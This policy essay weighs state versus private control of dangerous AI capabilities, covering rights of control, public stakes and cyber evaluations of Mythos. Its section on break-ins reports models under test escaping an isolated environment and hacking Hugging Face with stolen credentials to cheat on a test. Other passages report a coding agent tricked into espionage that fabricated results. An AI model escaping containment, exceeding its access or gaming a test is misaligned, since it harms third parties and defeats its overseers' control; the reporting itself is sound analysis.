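# Should the State Hold the Most Dangerous AI Capabilities? The Line Between Private and Public Control

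## What does it mean for an AI capability to be in state hands?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build the leading ones, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States. Customers use the models to write software, draft documents and do research. The same models have, or may come to have, dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm. Governments worry most about models finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale or helping someone make a biological weapon.

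States have kept tight control over other dangerous technologies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that American nuclear technology began in a wartime government programme, and that Washington has since allowed private firms into the field only under strict rules and authorized none to develop nuclear weapons. With AI, companies built the technology first, and officials are now working out how much of it the state should hold. To answer that, it helps to identify what the state could hold.

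### Models, weights and safeguards

A developer makes a model by feeding huge quantities of text, code and other data through thousands of specialised chips, while a training program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. Training takes months and a great deal of money, but the weights are a file that can be copied quickly and cheaply. The file can spread around the world within hours, which *The End of the Foundation Model Era* cites as a difference between AI and nuclear capability. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on guarded servers and let customers send requests over the internet.

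Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. The rest operate outside the model and include filters that scan questions and answers, checks on who is opening an account, and staff who look for misuse. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets its full capability without these outside safeguards, and can train the model further until it stops refusing.

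Dangerous AI capabilities, unlike warheads, are rarely separate from useful ones. A government can count warheads, lock them up and forbid everyone else to own them without disrupting ordinary businesses. But a model that understands a program well enough to repair a flaw usually understands it well enough to exploit that flaw, which is why the skill is called dual use. A developer can try to leave the relevant material out of training, but that seems more feasible for the details of a pathogen than for programming, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

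Anthropic's model Mythos is the standard example. The company judged it too good at offensive cyber work for general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. But *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a summer 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, stresses that Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic also offered the public a version of Mythos 5 called Fable 5. When US officials came to believe that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards, they temporarily restricted access to the whole model because they could not restrict the hacking skill alone. A state that wants such a skill out of private hands has to take over the entire model, including its service to ordinary customers, or settle for controlling who can reach the dangerous part.

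### Six rights of control

"Control" of a model includes at least six rights, each of which can be held by a different party. The first is the right to train the model. The second is custody, meaning physical and legal possession of the weights, with the duty to secure them. The third is release authority, the power to decide whether a model may be offered and to whom. The fourth is the right to choose individual users, which in a trusted-access scheme means admitting only vetted ones, such as defenders of critical software. The fifth is the right to use the capability offensively, for instance to break into a foreign network. The sixth is the right to the profits.

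Criminal law generally forbids private companies to break into other people's systems, so in practice only a state can lawfully hold the right to offensive use. But the state may exercise that right on its own terms or on a supplier's. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to classified government systems early on but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to these limits in early 2026, though no one involved sought a stake in the company. The Cairo Review interprets the dispute as one over who sets the limits of use.

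The table shows where each right usually sits under six arrangements. Contracts and statutes vary the details a good deal.

| Arrangement | Train | Hold the weights | Decide on release | Choose users | Use offensively | Take the profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Company, with duties to report | Company | Company | Company | State, on the company's terms | Company |
| Licensing | Company, with a permit | Company, to state security standards | Company, with a permit | Company, within the licence | State, on the company's terms | Company |
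| Trusted access | Company | Company | Company or state | Company or state, from a vetted list | State, if on the list | Company |
| Defence contractor | Company, partly to state order | Company, with copies in state facilities | State for classified models, company for the rest | State for classified models, company for the rest | State | Company |
| State laboratory run by a contractor | Contractor, to state order | State, with the contractor as guard | State | State | State | State, less the contractor's fee |
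| Full nationalization | State | State | State | State | State | State |

The contractor-run laboratory is the least familiar of these outside the United States. Sandia National Laboratories carries out a government mission for the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, but a subsidiary of the industrial company Honeywell manages the laboratory and employs its staff. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), written by a Sandia employee, describes this arrangement in its acknowledgements.

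Profits are the last thing to pass to the state. Release authority can pass much earlier, because a licensing agency can stop a launch without owning anything. A trusted-access program can be under private or state control, depending on who chooses the approved users. Anthropic chose them for Mythos. A government could insist on choosing them instead, and the company's customers might hardly notice the change.

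The state can take over even the right to train frontier models without buying or seizing the companies that build them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which the US government brings the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) into one project under its direct control. If that project took up most of the available computing power, private companies could no longer train frontier models, even though they would keep their owners.

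### Soft nationalization

Since 2024 some writers on AI policy have used the term "soft nationalization" for growing state control over private AI companies without a transfer of ownership. The idea rests on a guess that a government worried about national security wants to know what a new model can do, protect the weights from theft, deny the model to hostile states, and get priority access to it in a crisis. It can achieve each of these aims through a separate measure: inspectors stationed at the company, security rules for staff and servers, checks on customers, permits for large training runs. Ownership would add little. Shareholders would sue, compensation would be enormous, and several frontier developers are part of companies worth more than a trillion dollars whose other products depend on them. On this view, governments add measures as their worries grow and seize a company only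 if everything else has failed.

That argument is good for ordinary times but weaker for an emergency. A government that came to see AI as decisive for national survival could probably find the money and legal authority to act, and objections about shareholder value would not delay it for long. Defenders of the soft version can fairly answer that politicians learn slowly and would try milder tools first, but a government that started with those tools could still end up taking full control.

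The Cairo Review goes further and treats ownership as almost a distraction. It argues that custody, release authority, access and the final say in a dispute matter more, and that formal seizure is only the far end of a continuum. It expects the United States to move along that continuum in stages. The government would first learn more about what firms have, through reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then limit some releases, require vetted users and gain a say over high-risk cyber and biological capabilities. Later, it would integrate AI into its own operations, with classified development, secure facilities for selected models and government priority over chips and power. The likely end point is something like the defence industry, where firms stay private but work under security clearances and put the government first in a crisis.

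The Fable 5 dispute is the best evidence for this reading. A company had judged its model ready for the public, the government disagreed, and access stopped, though no shares changed hands. The dispute also complicates the word "company" in the table, because public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business, which hosts AI models for other firms, alerted officials. When a developer rents its machines, two firms already share custody before any government gets involved, and The Cairo Review expects control over release to become split three ways.

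Its claim that soft nationalization is "already underway" is harder to assess because it depends on what the term includes. If reporting duties and voluntary testing count as a first stage, then airlines and drug makers, which face far heavier regulation, were partly nationalized long ago. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, uses a still broader definition that covers subsidies, procurement, export controls, equity stakes and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has begun. That is true under this definition, but a subsidy and a veto affect a dangerous capability in very different ways, so it is more informative to ask which of the six rights has moved, and to whom.

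China shows that a state can steer AI companies without fully owning them. Its leading AI developers are mostly private or partly private firms, which the state influences through model registration rules, procurement, the allocation of computing power and Communist Party channels. With so many tools, the state has little need to nationalize these firms, and doing so might drive away their best researchers. The Cairo Review therefore places China further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to running its AI companies in practice.

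### Why public shareholdings are a different question

In June 2026 a second argument about AI and the state began, over public ownership of shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half of the largest AI companies. Days later President Trump said that the government might take stakes too. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching a public stake to officials well before either Sanders or Trump spoke. Commentators immediately called the idea "nationalization."

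OpenAI's version is about money. By July the company was discussing a 5% stake for the government, with other AI companies giving similar shares, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The shares would go into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that the White House had published no details of its own plans as of July. When TIME later asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

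Trump had in mind a deal like the government's with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, as a passive owner. Intel said the stake came with no board seat and no governance or information rights. On the same terms at an AI developer, the government would have a claim on future profits but no right, as a shareholder, to information about what the newest model can do.

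The size of a government's holding is also a poor guide to the power that comes with it. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* describes the government's "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions. Ziady reports that in June 2026, when the 5% stake was still only an idea, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its coming GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. That request dealt directly with release and access, which the stake would not have covered.

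The Sanders plan is at least a partial exception. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, published by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, a company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI business would issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of the total. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* calculates that a firm with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. The senator's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, promises a first annual payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in the country. But a seven-member commission would also vote all the Treasury's shares and fill as many board seats as those votes could win, and the directors it elected could put public safety or worker welfare ahead of the company's financial interest.

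Sanders's staff regard that power as the main purpose of the 50% stake. Hajdari reports in *Public ownership of AI?* that Altman told the senator he accepted the principle but not the 50%, and that a Sanders spokesperson tied the figure to public decision-making power. Half the votes is enough to defeat any resolution that needs a majority, so the commission could plausibly delay the launch of a model it thought dangerous. But votes and board seats do not by themselves give the government possession of the model's weights or give intelligence agencies the right to use them.

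Free-market critics doubt that any of these distinctions would last. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argues that government participation in profits "inevitably becomes government participation in direction". "Inevitably" is too strong, because Intel's terms show that a government can agree to give up its say in a company, though nobody has yet tried such terms on a frontier AI company. To guard against a stake turning into influence, Kalash would put it in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with its votes capped or suspended.

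The more likely problem is that the state will be too lenient with companies it partly owns. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. A government with that much at risk has a reason to want the company to grow. If that government also decides which models are too dangerous to sell, it loses money whenever it blocks one.

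## Why might some AI capabilities belong with the state?

Bank economists, socialists, a security expert and a venture capitalist all argued in 2026 for more state control over AI, and they would agree on little else. The reasons that concern dangerous capabilities fit together into one argument:

1. Some AI capabilities amount to weapons of mass harm, or soon will.
2. Private parties may not hold weapons of mass harm.
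3. AI companies face commercial pressure to build and sell such capabilities anyway, and cannot keep the weights from hostile states.
4. Decisions that put whole populations at risk need public authority.
5. So the state should hold these capabilities.

Evidence could in principle settle the claims about weapons, commerce and theft, which are factual, but the claims about what private parties may hold and who should decide are moral. The conclusion goes further than the premises, because "hold" could refer to any of the six rights of control, from training a model to collecting the profits. Someone could accept all four premises and conclude only that a public agency should decide which models companies may release.

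### When does a model count as a weapon?

The economics blogger Noah Smith defends comparing AI to weapons in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that chatbots could only teach people to do harm, whereas agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, might do it for them. Smith imagines a teenager who gets past an agent's safeguards, tells it to design a deadly virus that spreads before anyone falls ill, and has it order a sample from a laboratory by post. He asks why the public may use such a tool when the law keeps armed tanks out of private hands.

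That teenager could succeed only if the safeguards failed, the agent was good at designing viruses, and a laboratory made the virus without asking who wanted it. A government could intervene at any of these points and leave the model with the company. Smith himself raises cars as a counterexample, since a driver can kill a crowd and yet most people accept private cars for their benefits. He suspects that agents aren't regulated like guns mainly because nobody has yet committed an atrocity with one. He may be right about the politics, but the comparison with cars still supports licences and inspections better than state custody.

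Tanks are also a less clear example than Smith suggests. US federal law lets a private citizen own one with a working gun if the government approves and registers the gun. The outright bans on private possession cover things like nuclear and biological weapons, which have almost no peaceful use. The claim that models are weapons is weakest here, because frontier models have many peaceful uses.

In a May 2026 newspaper article, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, compared AI to nuclear technology, which states keep under tight control because it can power a city or destroy one. In *Kopi Time E178*, a DBS podcast episode in which they answer their critics, they cite reasons besides safety, listing strategic importance, fair distribution and a "common imperative".

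Vikram Khanna replies to them in The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* He points out that a state can fence a reactor and inspect an enrichment plant, but AI is code and know-how that has already spread to thousands of researchers and millions of laptops. This is a good objection to nationalizing AI in general, but a weaker one to the narrower proposal, because a company's newest unreleased model is not on anyone's laptop. Khanna more or less accepts this, since he finds the nuclear analogy most plausible for frontier models and concludes that the state must "hold the keys to the small number of systems capable of a meltdown". He does not specify which keys, and the tools he recommends, such as mandatory testing before launch, would leave the models with the companies. Nuclear power is also an awkward precedent for public ownership, since private companies own most American nuclear power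 stations.

Smith also fears that a few companies will become stronger than governments, and this calls for a different remedy. The teenager is dangerous because a destructive tool might reach millions of people, and better safeguards or stricter checks on users would help with that, whoever owned the model. But if a company builds a superintelligence and keeps it under control, Smith argues, its chief executive in effect rules the world, and if several companies do, the world has a handful of warlords. Even perfect safeguards against customers would not prevent this, because the threat comes from the companies themselves.

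From this he concludes that a company demanding full control over frontier AI is demanding the right to own nuclear weapons. In his view, it must either submit to the state's monopoly on force or try to overthrow the state. But submission can take many forms. A company that keeps its weights under a licence, with on-site inspectors and an agency that can stop a launch, has already given up full control. The argument also depends on the forecast that models will come to rival an army. If they never do, the state would have no need to take them to guard against warlords, though misuse would still be a concern.

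### Commercial pressure and theft

OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who distrusted corporate AI development. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that the market then captured both companies. They say a frontier model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears, so its developer has little time to earn back the cost of training. Open-weight and Chinese competitors, a few months behind, give similar models away. A company that spends an extra half-year on safety tests could lose most of what the model would have earned.

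Anthropic's Mythos fits this account fairly well. The company announced the model in spring 2026 and only about two months later was selling Fable 5, the public version with safeguards. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, finds the company's conduct understandable because the leading labs have lost tens of billions of dollars on models that cheaper rivals soon copy. Yet Anthropic did hold back a valuable product for two months, so commercial pressure does not decide every case.

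The commercial market that creates the pressure to sell also pays for the models. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, explained on the talk show TBPN why AI began in private firms when nuclear weapons did not. In Intel's early days, he said, its co-founder Robert Noyce chose to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it, because only a mass market could repay the upfront costs. Thompson said the gap between the government and commercial markets is far wider for AI, putting government contracts in the single-digit billions, against industry spending approaching a trillion dollars a year. A state that reserved frontier models for itself would remove the pressure to sell, but also most of the revenue. Rules that bind every developer equally would reduce that pressure with less loss of revenue, since a cautious company would no longer lose customers to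 a careless one.

The theft argument owes much to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he warned that the labs' security would not stop Chinese intelligence services and that no start-up could handle superintelligence. He forecast some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, from Faster, Please!, describes the project he had in mind as a voluntary consortium of labs and cloud companies organized by Washington.

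As of December 2026 there is no such consortium. Governments have instead acquired the stakes, contracts and vetoes that Kalash counts as nationalization. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that the Pentagon has also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make businesses accept government contracts for critical goods. The dates Aschenbrenner gave have not passed yet, but so far he looks right that security officials would want a say, though not about how they would get it.

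His worry about theft is plausible. A foreign intelligence service can bribe an engineer, tamper with hardware or wait for years, and a company that serves customers over the internet cannot take its servers offline. But he compares real companies with an ideal state. The US National Security Agency lost control of its own hacking tools, strangers published them, and in 2017 attackers used one in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. The state can also give a company much of the same protection, through background checks, warnings about spies and secure buildings, without taking the weights. Anyone who argues for state custody because company security is weak would have to show that the state guards weights better and that it cannot share its methods with companies.

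### Executives nobody elected

Even if a company were perfectly secure, someone would still have to decide how its AI is used. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), Erik Torenberg of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz imagines that a private corporation, rather than the Manhattan Project, built the atomic bomb in 1945. The corporation offers President Truman a version that disarms itself over populated areas, keeps an arsenal without that limit for its own use, and asks him to trust its executives. Torenberg admits that the right answer is not obvious, but he argues that anyone who objects to the government taking control has to explain why someone else deserves that power.

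Most people would not want the corporation to have the last word. The story leaves out Congress, though. A legislature could forbid the bombing of cities, or forbid companies to keep bombs, and then neither the president nor the executives would decide alone. Military AI in 2026 has much the same gap. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* objects to appeals to democratic accountability because Congress had passed no laws on military uses of AI. Without legislation, an order from one government department has some public authority, since the department answers to an elected president, but much less than a statute would give it.

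The worry about the companies is still serious. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) points out that four trustees elect most of Anthropic's board, and that one of them runs a leading national security think tank. Such a trust can protect a company from shareholders who want profits sooner, but it does not make the company answer to the public, which cannot appoint or dismiss the trustees.

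The journalist Spencer Ackerman takes the most radical position in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He begins with a draft bill that Anthropic supports, which would let regulators block a model that risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing a billion dollars of damage. He reads the threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because criminal law and lawsuits would still apply below it. His better point is that the people at risk from AI have to rely on what those who profit from it tell them. Some AI researchers say publicly that their work could kill everyone, and outsiders cannot tell whether to believe them or to suspect a sales pitch before a stock market listing.

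In a follow-up three days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman calls this "a sovereignty question" and wants the government to seize the companies without payment, using the Defense Production Act. The act seems insufficient for that, because it concerns contracts and priorities, and the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. He also fears that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but seizure under present conditions would hand it to that same state.

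Schneier and Sanders want a gentler transfer, and only if the companies fail in the market. Congress would oversee the researchers, much as it oversees national laboratories, and public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. They say one benefit is that the most important models could become open and transparent. That is close to the opposite of what the weapons argument implies for a model that can attack power grids. Public ownership can mean letting everyone inspect a capability or hardly anyone, and people who favour it for reasons of fairness often mean the first.

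Much of the left's debate over nationalizing AI is about jobs, including two Jacobin articles whose arguments don't depend on whether a model can build a weapon. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict mass unemployment have little reason to complain if the public takes a share of their companies. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that changing who owns the technology would not change the fact that it is designed to cheapen labour.

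A libertarian would doubt that the power of these companies will last. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) recalls that many people in the 2010s thought Facebook too dominant to leave alone, and then teenagers moved to other platforms. That example is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities than about market share. One bad decision by a company with a temporary lead could be enough to cause serious harm, and several competitors may carry more risk than one.

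In early 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", Slashdot reports, though he thought this unlikely on the current path and preferred a close partnership. His remark was not an offer, and when asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon an AGI, the company's head of national security partnerships said no, because "We control which models we deploy". Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that the podcaster Casey Newton also doubted that Altman wanted a takeover, at least for now.

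State control also raises the question of which public should have authority. A dangerous model can harm people anywhere, but only Americans elect the American government. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) notes that the AI giants are subject to US law and argues that Canada should not depend on them. If a capability moved from a company in San Francisco to an agency in Washington, Canadians would still have no vote over who controls it.

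### Does it matter that states will take control anyway?

Thompson's best-known argument seems to make the moral premises unnecessary. He published it in March 2026 in the essay *Anthropic and Alignment*, after the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over the company's limits on military use. In the passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, Thompson starts from the frequent comparison of AI to nuclear weapons by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Thompson argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. Today's models are obviously not that powerful, he writes, but Amodei himself expects them to become so. Thompson concludes that either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

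Readers disagreed about what kind of claim Thompson's article made. The journalist Nilay Patel called it a case for fascism, while Gruber, a technology blogger, read it as a case against rule by corporations. Thompson told TBPN that it was "not a normative article" and that he regretted leaving out a sentence saying so. By "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to those with power. He would have liked Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance, and he thought the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were probably too broad.

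Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, replies that an action can be predictable without being acceptable. Governments have often crushed people who stood up to them, and this has never shown that they were right to do it. He accepts that Thompson may be describing how powerful actors behave, but thinks the essay slips from description into advice about what everyone else should put up with.

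Thompson's essay contains a moral argument as well as a prediction. Noahpinion quotes him objecting that Amodei is neither elected nor accountable to the public, whereas the Pentagon answers to an elected president. This is the claim about public authority, and it would hold even if the government were too weak to enforce it. If the prediction is right and states will not tolerate private rivals, companies and legislators should settle the terms of control early, while there is time to write safeguards into law.

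Wiblin also doubts that the prediction explains what happened. A government that saw AI companies as private nuclear powers would presumably deal with the whole industry, worry about leaks to China and ask Congress for new laws. Instead, the government punished only Anthropic, over a contract, and he says it accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic. This is a reason not to treat the dispute as proof of Thompson's theory, though the theory could still be right about stronger models.

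Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms company Anduril, argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to judge who is a civilian, and that elected leaders should make that judgement. Wiblin agrees that this could be a good reason for the military to find another supplier. But he denies that democracy obliges a company to sell whatever the government wants, and he cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company limits on military use as to reject them. Wiblin is defending a company's right to refuse a customer. Whether a company may keep a weapon-like capability and sell it to others is a separate question, on which he has called for government oversight for years.

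### Functions that are public by nature

Most of these arguments depend on who would guard a model better or release it more carefully. Some political philosophers argue that certain tasks belong to the state even if a private firm would do them just as well.

The usual starting point is Max Weber's 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, which defines the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Smith's argument about warlords relies on the same idea. But Weber was describing what states are, and he added that others may use force as far as the state permits. His definition requires the state to have the final say over force but not to possess every weapon, so it leaves room for security guards and arms manufacturers.

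Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel make the moral case in *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), which is about prisons and mercenaries, not AI. They argue that punishment is a public condemnation of a crime, which only someone acting in the name of the state can deliver. To act in the state's name, officials must defer to the public's judgement of what the common interest requires, and they can do this only within a shared practice in which politicians can guide them and step in at any time. A private contractor is outside that practice. Even if it means well and obeys its contract, it relies on its own judgement wherever the contract is silent. So, they conclude, a private prison does not really punish, however humane it is, and a mercenary company does not really fight the nation's war.

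This argument applies fairly clearly to offensive uses of AI. Breaking into a foreign power's network resembles an act of war, and a company should not do it on its own judgement, even if it has the best hackers. The argument does not apply to repairing a flaw in hospital software, because the repair is worth the same whoever makes it. It also does not rule out private firms building offensive tools, just as it does not rule out their building tanks. It therefore supports reserving offensive use to the state, but does not settle who should train or hold the AI systems.

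Chiara Cordelli's *The Privatized State* (2020) makes a broader argument, because it is about discretion. Cordelli builds on Immanuel Kant's idea that people need a state even if everyone means well, since without one each person imposes a private view of justice on the rest. She argues that governments recreate that condition inside the state when they give wide powers to private organizations, because people who were never authorized to do so then decide others' rights and duties. A company that decides how much pandemic risk is acceptable in return for a useful product seems to be doing something similar to everybody at once.

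A company that launches a risky product is arguably not exercising delegated power, and car makers also impose risks on strangers. But car makers must meet safety standards set by a public authority, and such standards are mostly missing for the most dangerous AI capabilities. Cordelli's argument gives a strong reason to create them. It gives a weaker reason for state custody, since rules can limit a company's discretion while the weights stay on its servers. The argument also applies to officials. If a minister could decide in private which models to withdraw and who may use them, with no statute to limit the choice, the public would still be subject to a judgement it had not authorized.

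## Should AI that can carry out large cyber operations be reserved to the state?

The case for state control is easiest to test on cyber operations, because the capability already exists and governments have had their own hacking tools for decades. The state also already has a legal monopoly of sorts on breaking into other people's computers. Giving it sole control of the AI models that could do this would be new.

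### What the models can do

Anthropic announced a preview version of Mythos on 7 April 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that the model, working on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders, and by June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

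Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured how well Claude Mythos Preview can carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the second, a model has to attack a simulated company network. An attack on one such network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

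The AI Security Institute found that a later version of the same preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to solve. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then outpaced the faster estimate too.

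Nobody was defending these simulated networks, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that it can take over a small, badly protected company once it is inside, but not how it would do against a bank. Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) summarises their argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If it does, a government that wanted the capability out of private hands in spring 2026 would have had to take over at least two companies' models.

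Attackers also began using AI before the best models were available to them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organizations. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing, and it then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that the model fabricated some results, so people had to check them. The campaign still counts against private custody in one respect, because a foreign intelligence operation used the model as a customer even though the company had secured the weights.

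### Break-ins by models under test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its most capable models, with their safeguards reduced, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models worked their way through OpenAI's research systems to a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in podcast notes from the software company GRC, they inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have solutions to the test. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat, using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws.

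Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

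Newspapers wrote that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this shifts the blame away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to seal the test environment. They are right about the failure to seal it, but nobody had asked the models to cheat, and a model that looks for ways around its test is harder to contain than an ordinary hacking program.

These incidents are the best evidence that companies are not yet fit to hold such models, but weaker evidence that a state would be. Measuring how dangerous a model is requires running it with the safeguards off, and a government laboratory that did so on a badly configured network would get the same result. Governments have experience running computers with no connection to the outside world, but a regulator could require the same isolation at a company's test facility without changing who owns the model.

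### From flaw to fix: the PHP emergency

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider take control. A defender who finds one normally has to show that it is exploitable, or the program's busy maintainers may not treat it as urgent. The defender reports it privately, the maintainers write and publish a correction, called a patch, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. An attacker uses the same skill and does the same work to find a mistake and learn how to exploit it, but then uses it against a target instead of reporting it.

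Publishing a patch starts a race between attackers and the users who need to install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. When the website software WordPress issued an emergency fix on 17 July 2026, attacks began about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

The October 2026 emergency in PHP, a free programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, arose from a flaw its developers had noticed in 2024. They saw that PHP could misbehave when it ran out of memory, but could not work out how anyone would turn that into an attack, as a BBC correspondent explains in ITWeb's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack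 of staff and funding*. In June 2026, a security engineer on a six-month grant wrote in the foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* that there had not yet been much time to help PHP itself.

AI models then helped turn a worry into an attack. Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) dates the first report to PHP to 1 August, and a second team found the flaws independently later that month. The two teams worked at the security companies Calif and Wiz. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says that a person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. But Wiz's researchers told Help Net Security, for *PHP2Shell* (2026), that the attack needed a chain of steps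 at the edge of what people could manage, and that frontier models had substantially lowered the barrier.

PHP planned to publish the patch on 22 October. On 17 October a decoy server run by Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, and it is still unclear how the attacker knew of them. On the afternoon of 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began circulating on social media. PHP moved the release forward a day, and about half an hour later Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's post-mortem, reports that more than 100 internet addresses had used scanning tools named after the bug by the time the patch came out at 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

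Many organizations took services offline. According to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026), they included Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the site where it published security advice.

The damage seems to have been smaller than the alarm suggested. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts by the evening of 21 October, but about a third of the traffic that Fastly stored from the named tools was self-labelled as defensive checking. The hosting company Webglobe says in Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* that PHP's security team found no working attack among the samples that spread just after the release. Three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes one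 serious case, in which an intruder got through a firewall into a network affiliated with the US government and went after its user accounts. Others may still come to light.

The last step, installing the updates, was the slow one. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that were no longer supported. Webglobe needed about three hours to update the supported versions on its 1,200 servers, and then had to write its own fixes for the oldest versions.

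### What a state monopoly would have changed

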